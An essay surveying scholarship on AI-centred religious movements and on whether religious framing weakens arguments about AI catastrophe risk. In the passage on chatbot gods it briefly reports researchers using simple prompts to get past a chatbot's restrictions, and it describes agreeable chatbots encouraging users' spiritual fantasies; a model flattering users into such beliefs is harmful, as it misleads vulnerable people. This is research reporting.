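Doctrine is the only marker with solid evidence. Levandowski, the founder, could appoint a board because his own paperwork gave him that power, which in Weber's terms is legal authority. Charismatic authority would require people who believed in him, and reporters found plenty of interest in Levandowski but no disciples to interview.

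The doctrine also made worship difficult. The European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* asks how anyone can pray to a god that does not exist yet. At best, members could help produce the god and encourage its moral growth. A movement can form around a saviour who has yet to come, as Annie Besant's followers showed while they waited for their World Teacher. But they had an order to join and could see the boy who was expected to fill that role.

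### Why it stayed small

Ryan Lemasters, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, proposes conditions under which religious transhumanist groups last in *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement* (2024). He starts with three conditions from the sociologist Rodney Stark's general model of religious success: a charismatic leader, a high birth rate, and motivated volunteers who teach the young and recruit outsiders. Lemasters thinks these do not explain why the Mormon Transhumanist Association, the largest and longest-running group of its kind, has lasted since 2006, so he suggests four others.

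A group should fit reasonably well with the dominant religion around it, so that people can join without losing their families and friends. It should tie its teaching closely to science and emphasise the right technology at the right time. It should promise something that neither religion nor technology can deliver alone. It should draw converts from an established, like-minded group whose members are dissatisfied. The Mormon association does all of this to some degree. Many of its members belong or once belonged to the Latter-day Saints. The church teaches that humans may become exalted, and these members can interpret that teaching as a project for technology.

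Lemasters doesn't discuss Way of the Future, but it badly failed the first of his conditions. American Christians who read about a man-made Godhead thought of idols, and Patheos directed its readers to passages in Isaiah and Jeremiah that mock people for worshipping what they have carved. On the second condition, the church chose a technology that was about to become hugely important, but in 2017 few people had held a long conversation with a machine.

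Levandowski's promise was weaker than the Mormon one. He offered good treatment by a future superintelligence, but he thought the superintelligence would arrive whatever anyone did, and a person could be kind to machines or work on making AI safe without joining a church. The church also had no obvious source of converts. AI professionals share an interest but are not a congregation with grievances, and many have no religion to be dissatisfied with.

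The model fits, but this is only modest evidence for it. Lemasters built it around one small association and calls the model speculative. He also describes the model as sufficient in one place and its conditions as necessary but not sufficient in another. A simpler explanation is that a church with no regular meetings, whose founder spent years in court, had little chance to recruit anyone. A real test of the four conditions would need a group that tried to grow and failed.

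### The Turing Church and its two gods

Mercer and Trothen consider the Turing Church arguably a new religious movement. It grew out of online transhumanist discussions and has links to the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which William Sims Bainbridge helped to found. The closest thing it has to a scripture is *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018) by Giulio Prisco, an Italian-born futurist and one of the church's founders, who calls the book a "loose collection of ideas, visions, and tales". According to Singler, Prisco thinks the Enlightenment took away many people's sense of purpose, and he wants to restore it by scientific means. He hopes that people will travel to the stars, find gods there, build gods, become gods, and resurrect the dead.

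Prisco offers two models of God. The Natural God emerges from intelligent life inside the physical universe and gradually gains complete mastery of space and time. In this model, no god has to exist at the beginning, and human beings or their machines may become part of one. The Sysop God operates a computer simulation in which we already live, so we and everything around us are information in a machine at a higher level of reality.

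Around 2002, Singularitarians argued about a Sysop that people would build. Prisco's Sysop instead runs the universe from outside, so it is a creator as well as a ruler. That makes it much harder to deny that it is a god, and Prisco doesn't want to. He complains of transhumanists' "knee-jerk reactions" to anything that sounds religious, but concedes that most of them prefer to leave God out.

Prisco also aims to "hack religion", by which he means using existing faiths as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas based on science. He is involved with the Mormon Transhumanist Association and borrows from Mormon and Buddhist thought. This approach is close to Lemasters's first and fourth conditions, since people would not have to leave a familiar religion to accept the new ideas. But it makes the movement's size hard to determine. If a Methodist reads Prisco, likes the idea of technological resurrection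 and keeps attending the same chapel, Prisco's plan has worked, but the Turing Church may not have gained a member. Singler describes a book, a founder and a network of related groups, but gives no count of adherents.

### What 181 tweets can show

Singler looked for religious language outside any group by studying 181 "blessed by the algorithm" tweets, dated from 7 September 2014 to 9 October 2019. She found them by searching in Tweetdeck, a tool for viewing Twitter, and sorted them by hand into seven types.

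Fifty-four tweets, the largest type, were general statements such as "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm." Another 33 concerned luck in app-based work, 31 the success or failure of something the user had posted, and 19 the quality of recommendations on services such as Spotify. Fifteen used specifically religious language, seven were negative, and three referred to science fiction. The remaining 19 combined types. Singler also searched for "cursed by the algorithm" and found only seven tweets.

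The numbers jumped in March 2018 because of the post about the Lyft driver. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, wrote in it that he had an "eerie feeling" the phrase might become a common way to describe a day. Other users replied or shared the post with comments. The peak is better evidence of how quickly an executive's remark could spread on his own company's platform than of how many drivers felt blessed.

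Singler is more interested in how people think the algorithm chooses. In the tweets, users suggested that a person could win its favour with money, luck, prayer, virtue or a deal with the devil. Most of these are familiar ways of approaching a god. Some users wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural, perhaps because they knew that YouTube and Spotify run on different systems.

Singler argues that even jokes can help legitimate a religion. If people repeat a phrase often enough, later users can point to the earlier conversation as a sort of tradition, and the conversation draws more attention to any group with similar ideas. Jediism is her earlier example. This is plausible, but the tweets don't show it producing an AI religion. Nobody in the study joins the Turing Church after reading one, and Singler says that demonstrating a direct effect on wider discussion would take a much larger offline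 study.

She also acknowledges that the phrase was never common and that she isn't trying to prove a growing trend. A search for one exact phrase cannot show how many people think of algorithms as gods, because it misses people who express the idea in other words and counts people who use the phrase without believing it.

### Gods found in chatbots

Chatbots let people talk to an AI they might revere. In March 2023 McArthur predicted in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* that religions devoted to AI would soon emerge, because chatbots wrote fluently, imitated emotion and were improving fast. He thought it inevitable that people would see them as higher beings. By 2025 some people did, but the organised religions he expected are harder to document.

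Singler studies some of these beliefs as "LLM-theisms", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. In her March 2026 chapter, *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* (Singler), she traces the term to Matthew Watkins, who describes himself as an independent explorer of LLMs. In 2023 he and Jessica Rumbelow, who runs an AI company, found that certain unusual tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) led to very strange output. Images generated from the names "petertodd" and "leilan", two of these tokens, seemed to show a dark troll god and a goddess of light.

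The name "petertodd" may have come from material about a cryptocurrency expert in the model's training data. Watkins knew of this possibility and still took the pattern as a sign of something transcendent. A small community has since formed around such beliefs and is interested in "transmissions" attributed to the goddess Leilan. It has AI-generated priestesses and AI-generated professors of theology who discuss her in academic prose. Singler sent some of this work, without its author's name, to theologians at Cambridge. One found it breathless and uncritical, and wondered whether somebody had used AI.

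A researcher who came across the professors' scholarship without context might cite a follower's chatbot as an independent expert. Singler calls this generated scholarship "pseudo-etic" because it imitates the view of an outside observer, which scholars of religion call "etic" and distinguish from what insiders say. The priestesses also make the community look larger without adding any believers.

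Singler offers several explanations for why people find gods in chatbots without looking for them. Developers design the systems to be agreeable, people tend to treat fluent language as evidence of intelligence, and vague statements can seem personally meaningful, as horoscopes do. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, she adds that models have trained on religious and philosophical texts, so they can produce similar language when a user steers the conversation that way. She and Murray Shanahan, a roboticist, needed only simple prompts to get past the restrictions on Anthropic's model Claude and draw it into discussing eschatology. People send her new examples of supposed "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" every week, but people who have had such an experience are also the ones likely to write to her.

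Theta Noir is an artists' collective that awaits a benevolent superintelligence called MENA. Its language of prophecy and ritual would suit either a new religion or an artwork about one, so it is unclear whether the group is sincere. Someone who follows it online may be a convert, a fan or merely curious, so counts of followers and press articles are poor measures of its membership. Scholars would need to know what people do because of Theta Noir, such as whether they meet, perform its rituals at home or use its teaching to make decisions.

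The Church of Molt appeared in early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their owners. Its creed, Crustafarianism, takes its imagery from lobsters shedding their shells. It also treats memory as sacred, a theme that suits programs that can't access earlier conversations unless somebody stores them.

Barker defines an NRM as a religion most of whose members are first-generation converts, but this definition is hard to apply here. Every agent is first-generation, but a program that posts a creed because of its training or its owner's instructions has not obviously converted to anything. The agents' owners may have prompted the religion, or just enjoyed it. A list of participating accounts would therefore not be a list of believers, and the church's considerable press coverage is even weaker evidence of how many people, if any, take it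 seriously. The church could still gain human followers, as Jediism did, if enough people repeat the joke.

### Charisma one user at a time

Morgan Shipley, a scholar of new religions at Michigan State University, thinks a chatbot can have charisma without a church. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026) concedes that AI has no collective creed, congregation or membership, and that most users don't regard their conversations as religious. But a chatbot answers at once, adapts to the user's circumstances and may recall earlier requests, so it can seem uniquely perceptive. It gains authority over each person separately, without the group of followers who together recognise a guru's gift. Recent scholarship calls this "generative charisma", because every exchange produces another apparently insightful reply.

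Shipley's account fits the view that something non-human can have charisma, but it is unclear whether users treat the chatbot as an authority. Shipley cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is far more people than any AI church can document, but using a chatbot this way doesn't imply reverence for it.

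GitaGPT, one of Shipley's examples, uses avatars of the god Krishna to give personal guidance drawn from the Bhagavad Gita. Shipley attributes its authority to the way it responds to each seeker, but a Hindu user may trust it because the words come from a scripture that the user's family has revered for generations. Its authority would then be traditional, despite the new format. A comparison with the same chatbot under a neutral name, without Krishna or the Gita, would help to separate the two explanations.

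Even if Shipley is right about charisma, the word "movement" remains a problem. Barker's typical NRM has members who distinguish themselves from outsiders, but a million people who each consult a private guru may not know that the others exist. They also share no doctrine, because the guru tells them different things. Heidelberg University's *AI and Religion* proposes the term "Artificial Religion" for a diffuse formation like this, made up of stories about AI, images and everyday use. The term does not require a congregation, but it also makes it hard to say who is an outsider.

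Users who gave up jobs, money or relationships because a chatbot told them to would be better evidence of charisma. A Rolling Stone article of May 2025 about people "losing loved ones to AI-fueled spiritual fantasies" comes closer to this than the Pew survey does. Singler cites the article as a sign of public resistance to chatbots, but asks whether the concern would have become so public if the fantasies had not been spiritual, and whether some of it comes from older fears about charismatic leaders and "cults".

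## Whether the religious description counts against concern about AI risk

Critics also often describe people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe in religious terms, though most of these people have never worshipped AI. The description fits them less well than it fits Kurzweil, because Geraci was writing about people who hope that machines will save them, whereas people who worry about AI risk usually want somebody to prevent a disaster.

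### Catastrophe without a paradise

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, draws a conclusion about policy directly from the resemblance between warnings about AI and religious stories. Thelot finds six stages in most apocalyptic stories: the world is in a bad state, a prophet gives a warning, troubles begin, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and utopia follows. In the AI version, human bodies are flawed and AI promises to free us from them. People lose their jobs, and a superintelligence threatens to end humanity. Then a researcher works out how to give it human values, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than for what they reveal about very old fears.

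Few people hold all six beliefs. The flawed body and the digital heaven come from optimists such as Moravec and Kurzweil, while the threat of extinction comes from pessimists such as Yudkowsky. Thelot also says that in both the Christian and the AI story, paradise requires a cataclysm first. Some people who fear AI expect a golden age if researchers make AI safe, but they think the catastrophe would prevent it. Wessinger's avertive apocalypticism, in which people can still prevent the disaster, is a closer match, though Elizabeth Clare Prophet's decrees against nuclear war were not much like safety research or regulation.

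A bigger difficulty is that a warning can fit the six stages whether it is true or false. To show that the stages also occur in secular stories, Thelot mentions an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid heading for Earth, their warnings would fit the same pattern, and governments would be foolish to ignore them because of that fit.

Thelot is more convincing on who would benefit from the promised utopia. Facial recognition systems misidentify Black people, and hiring software excludes disabled applicants, which gives reason to doubt that more powerful systems would serve everyone equally. But this objection is equally strong whether the risk of extinction is high or low.

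Epstein thinks the technology industry repeats religious patterns because people evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future, and because feeling in control is comforting. This is plausible for Kurzweil, who takes many pills and supplements every day in the hope of living until the Singularity. It is less plausible for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, since that belief is not obviously comforting. Epstein could answer that some people like a frightening story if it is big enough and they have a part in it. Even then, having a psychological motive for a belief doesn't make the belief false.

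### Reed and Singler on godlike machines

Randall Reed, a professor of religion at Appalachian State University, accepts that Christianity has shaped ideas about AI but still takes the danger seriously. In *A New Patheon* (2018), he argues that both thinkers and films usually give AI most of the characteristics of a monotheistic god, often a wrathful one, and that Christian apocalypticism inspired this picture. He contrasts it with the film *Her*, which he reads as imagining a pantheon of AIs. He still writes that a superintelligence "may become in fact an entity with god-like power" and therefore a danger to humanity.

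Singler quotes this passage in her article on the "blessed by the algorithm" tweets and replies that Reed overlooks how far such scenarios, and the debates about giving AI human values, are products of apocalyptic cultures. She adds that science fiction has also influenced the thought experiments, and that people move between fictional and real AI without noticing.

Both could be right, since Reed's claim is about what a machine might be able to do and Singler's is about why people imagine such a machine. A culture full of stories about wrathful gods might make people quicker to notice a real danger, or it might make them see one that isn't there. Singler's reply may remove one reason for believing in the risk, because if people brought up on the Book of Revelation and *The Terminator* would have come to fear AI whatever the facts, their fear is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. That wouldn't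 show that the risk is absent. The technical arguments would still need an answer, and Singler says her article does not try to solve the problem of aligning AI with human values.

Reed returned to the subject in *Gaps in Our Understanding*, a response to a podcast interview with Singler. He separates the question of whether AI is godlike from whether people treat it as a god, and agrees with her that they sometimes do. He then points out that drivers and YouTubers who speak of the algorithm's blessing are not just puzzled by the algorithm, because it affects how much they earn. He worries that religious language encourages people to plead with such systems instead of learning to understand and control them. He therefore sees the religious talk as a reason to pay closer attention to AI.

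A critic who thinks the resemblance to religion makes AI risk less likely has to explain why, because neither Geraci's comparison nor Amarasingam's gives a reason to think so. Geraci traced where the ideas came from and how far they had spread. Amarasingam assumed, for the sake of argument, that the futurologists' predictions would come true. Scholars who practise methodological agnosticism leave open whether such predictions are true.

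### Reference class tennis

The LessWrong user taw made the best-known attempt at such an explanation on the forum, which Yudkowsky founded. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (taw, 2010) uses the "outside view", which means predicting an outcome from what happened in a set of similar cases, called the reference class, and ignoring the details of the case at hand. taw put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that this class had a "consistent 0% success rate", as did beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. taw challenged readers to find a class in which such predictions usually came true.

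Experiments support the outside view. In one, researchers asked people for detailed plans of their Christmas shopping, and on average these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who gave no plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning had only made people more optimistic.

The method also protects people who cannot judge an argument for themselves. One commenter told taw's critics that it is easy to make a good-sounding case for almost anything, and that someone outside the field cannot tell well-supported facts from lies. Another commenter gave examples from economics. People have repeatedly predicted that a shortage of coal, food or oil would end economic growth, and each time the details looked alarming. Someone who ignored the details and looked only at other twenty-year periods since 1800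 would have predicted, correctly, that growth would continue.

Yudkowsky answered taw by placing taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he said also had a success rate of zero. He called this exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new class. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that shopping forecasts work because each new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Self-improving AI does not resemble failed prophecies that closely, and nobody has established that it resembles the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel more than it resembles the invention of farming.

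The economist Robin Hanson used history to reach a very different forecast from taw's. He counted four occasions when a faster kind of growth appeared with little warning. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that after the next such change, the economy would double every week or two. So forecasters who take the outside view can predict no great change or an enormous one, depending on which class of past events they use.

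Yudkowsky accused Hanson of using the outside view to cut off debate. Hanson called this unfair, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He said that inside and outside views differ only by degree, and that abstractions should be judged by how well grounded they are. This is a reasonable criticism of Yudkowsky, who said that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, he would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He picked those two cases himself, and they make a very small class.

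A further problem with predictions of human extinction is that anyone alive to count them will find that none has come true, however large the danger was each time.

Even so, taw's argument has some force. Another commenter, Roko, explained that reference classes work because things that are alike in visible ways tend to be alike in hidden ways. Resembling failed religious predictions is therefore evidence against a claim if false claims resemble them more often than true ones do.

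### How far an estimate should move

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent before noticing anything religious about the warnings. Suppose also that religious features, such as prophets and a promised transformation, appear in 60 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 90 per cent of cases where it isn't. Of 100 such cases, 20 would be real dangers, and 12 of these would have religious features. The other 80 would be false alarms, and 72 of these would have religious features. So 84 of the 100 cases look religious, and 12 of those 84 are real:

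(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 14 per cent

On these numbers, the resemblance should lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 14. Someone who thought a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe deserved government attention would probably think the same of 14 per cent, so Thelot's conclusion about policy doesn't follow.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the ratio between the two assumed rates, with 60 per cent of real dangers and 90 per cent of false ones attracting religious features. If the rates were equal, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. If only 10 per cent of real dangers attracted such features, it would fall to about 3 per cent. A researcher could replace these guesses by collecting past warnings of large disasters, true and false, and counting how many had religious features. Including nuclear weapons would raise the 60 per cent figure,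 since Elizabeth Clare Prophet built a religious message around a real danger. Including accurate warnings about unsafe dams or drugs would probably lower it, because few of them come with a vision of a new world. The researcher would also have to decide whose warnings to count. An engineer who fears AI but has no interest in immortality shows few of the religious features, so the adjustment hardly applies to that engineer's argument.

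Readers should also make this adjustment only once. If someone reads Geraci, then Epstein, then Thelot, and lowers the estimate by the same ratio each time, it will fall from 20 per cent to about 7, although all three describe much the same resemblance. Someone who was already suspicious of the warnings on religious grounds when choosing the 20 per cent shouldn't lower it at all.

### What the forecasting record adds

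Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that people underestimated AI progress far more often than they overestimated it. Critics who call AI a faith often suspect believers of the opposite error, exaggerating how fast it will improve. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a slight margin.

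Some of the errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. By his account, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme.

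This record counts against anyone who rejected fast progress in AI simply because it sounded like prophecy. But Todd scored forecasts of test results, revenue and the use of AI at work, and none of these measures whether people will upload their minds or whether AI will kill them. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and were right. His review is some evidence that very capable AI will come soon, which is one step in the usual argument for AI risk. The argument also requires that such an AI be uncontrollable or have harmful goals, and a FrontierMath score doesn't settle that. The review supports Kurzweil's hopes about as little, since an AI's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that anyone can copy a brain.

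### Using the comparison to find mistakes

James Hughes, a transhumanist, uses the language of millennialism to criticise his own movement. In 2005 he and Nick Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a research group on the movement's political left. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) looks for errors that transhumanists share with people in religious millennial movements.

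One error is fatalism. Many religious millennialists think history will reach its end whatever people do, and Hughes finds the same attitude in Singularitarians who think no war, ban or energy crisis could stop technological progress. Another is expecting to belong to the elect. Hughes thinks most Singularitarians assume they will be among the lucky humans who merge with the machines. A third error, which he calls "messianic", is relying on a rescuer. In 2008 he applied this label to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which hoped to build a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from hostile ones. He called the plan "magical thinking".

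These labels are useful because each raises a question someone can investigate. For example, if a person says that regulation cannot slow AI, a critic can ask for evidence from other technologies. Hughes doesn't deny that technology could cause a catastrophe, and he praises Bostrom's work on catastrophic risks for making transhumanists think seriously about regulation and security. But he isn't a neutral observer. His allies had recently lost control of the World Transhumanist Association's board to libertarians and Singularitarians, and he mostly criticizes those two groups.

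Hughes also worried about violence, which he thought could start when a small group came to believe that ordinary laws no longer mattered and that its own actions had world-historical importance. He expected the attackers to be enemies of transhumanism. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had killed three people in a campaign against modern technology, and in 2011 anarchists inspired by him listed the Singularity Institute among their targets. Hughes wondered why so few Singularitarians had taken direct action themselves. He thought this was partly because they rarely lived near comrades they could plan it with.

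In the following years, many of them did live together. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), describes several troubled groups among the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom Brennan describes as linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, staff first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people. Some later came to treat the occult as a real power, and rival factions fought each other with rituals.

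Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort to prevent it. Brennan thinks these stakes can make ordinary life seem pointless and small disputes seem enormous. Members of the Zizians and Leverage felt that they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Melton similarly says in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that members of millennial groups typically see themselves as key figures in human history.

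But belief in AI risk did not produce these groups by itself. Members of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, held the same beliefs. One of them was depressed and unemployed when he joined, and he got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, recovered, and now gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan found that groups with practical goals tended to stay healthy, while those whose members spent many hours analysing one another's minds did not. Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to their version of decision theory (the study of rational choice), under which they should always escalate when threatened. No single leader was to blame at Leverage, so it doesn't fit the popular picture of a cult with a controlling guru.

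Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists have more of these groups than other people do. One interviewee thought rationalists were no more dysfunctional than others, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Brennan also credits the community with some of the earliest warnings about AI and notes that a mostly rationalist team wrote *AI 2027*. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

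The abuse in these groups is not direct evidence of whether AI is dangerous, but the way members form beliefs affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If four housemates fear AI because they persuaded one another, an outsider should treat their opinion as little more than one person's. Brennan also advises readers to be more doubtful the longer and more abstract a chain of reasoning is, especially if it concludes that something is so important that nothing else matters. Some arguments for AI risk have this form, so the advice applies to them even when the person making them has no connection to a cult.

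### When prophecy fails

Critics sometimes assume that people who predict an AI catastrophe will keep believing in it whatever happens. The classic support for this idea is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the group decided that its goodness had saved the world and began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

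*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months, through press releases, magazines and a planned book. The psychologists also treated similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a visiting cemetery-plot salesman, which *When Prophecy Fails* presents as part of a period with little recruitment. On 18 December, she spent about an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, which it uses to illustrate the group's new zeal.

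The psychologists also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He came back and announced that his doubts had gone, and only then did Martin write the message saying that the group had saved the world. Kelly reports that Martin later recanted and that the group soon dissolved.

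Not everyone thinks this refutes the theory. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but says Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin and her closest followers deepened their belief in UFOs. Martin later had a long career channelling Jesus and extraterrestrials as Sister Thedra. Her followers may therefore have given up the prediction while keeping much of the outlook behind it.

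Other studies give more reason to doubt that failed prophecies usually strengthen a group. Researchers who watched a Pentecostal group and a Bahá'í group after predicted disasters failed to occur did not find the burst of recruitment that Festinger described, and the Bahá'í group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Yet Melton and other scholars of new religions have often held that such groups survive. Kelly thinks they were misled partly because surviving groups are much easier to find and study than vanished ones.

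The rationalists had relied on the book too. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post about Kelly's article, points out that Yudkowsky used it as a source for an essay on how groups' beliefs change. Nobody can safely use Martin's followers to predict how people who fear AI would react to a failed forecast. Gordon Worley described Singularitarians who thought that if the Singularity didn't happen by 2030, a disaster would probably be the reason. They would make a better test. Researchers would need to record these Singularitarians' beliefs before 2030, and afterwards find those who left as well as those who stayed.
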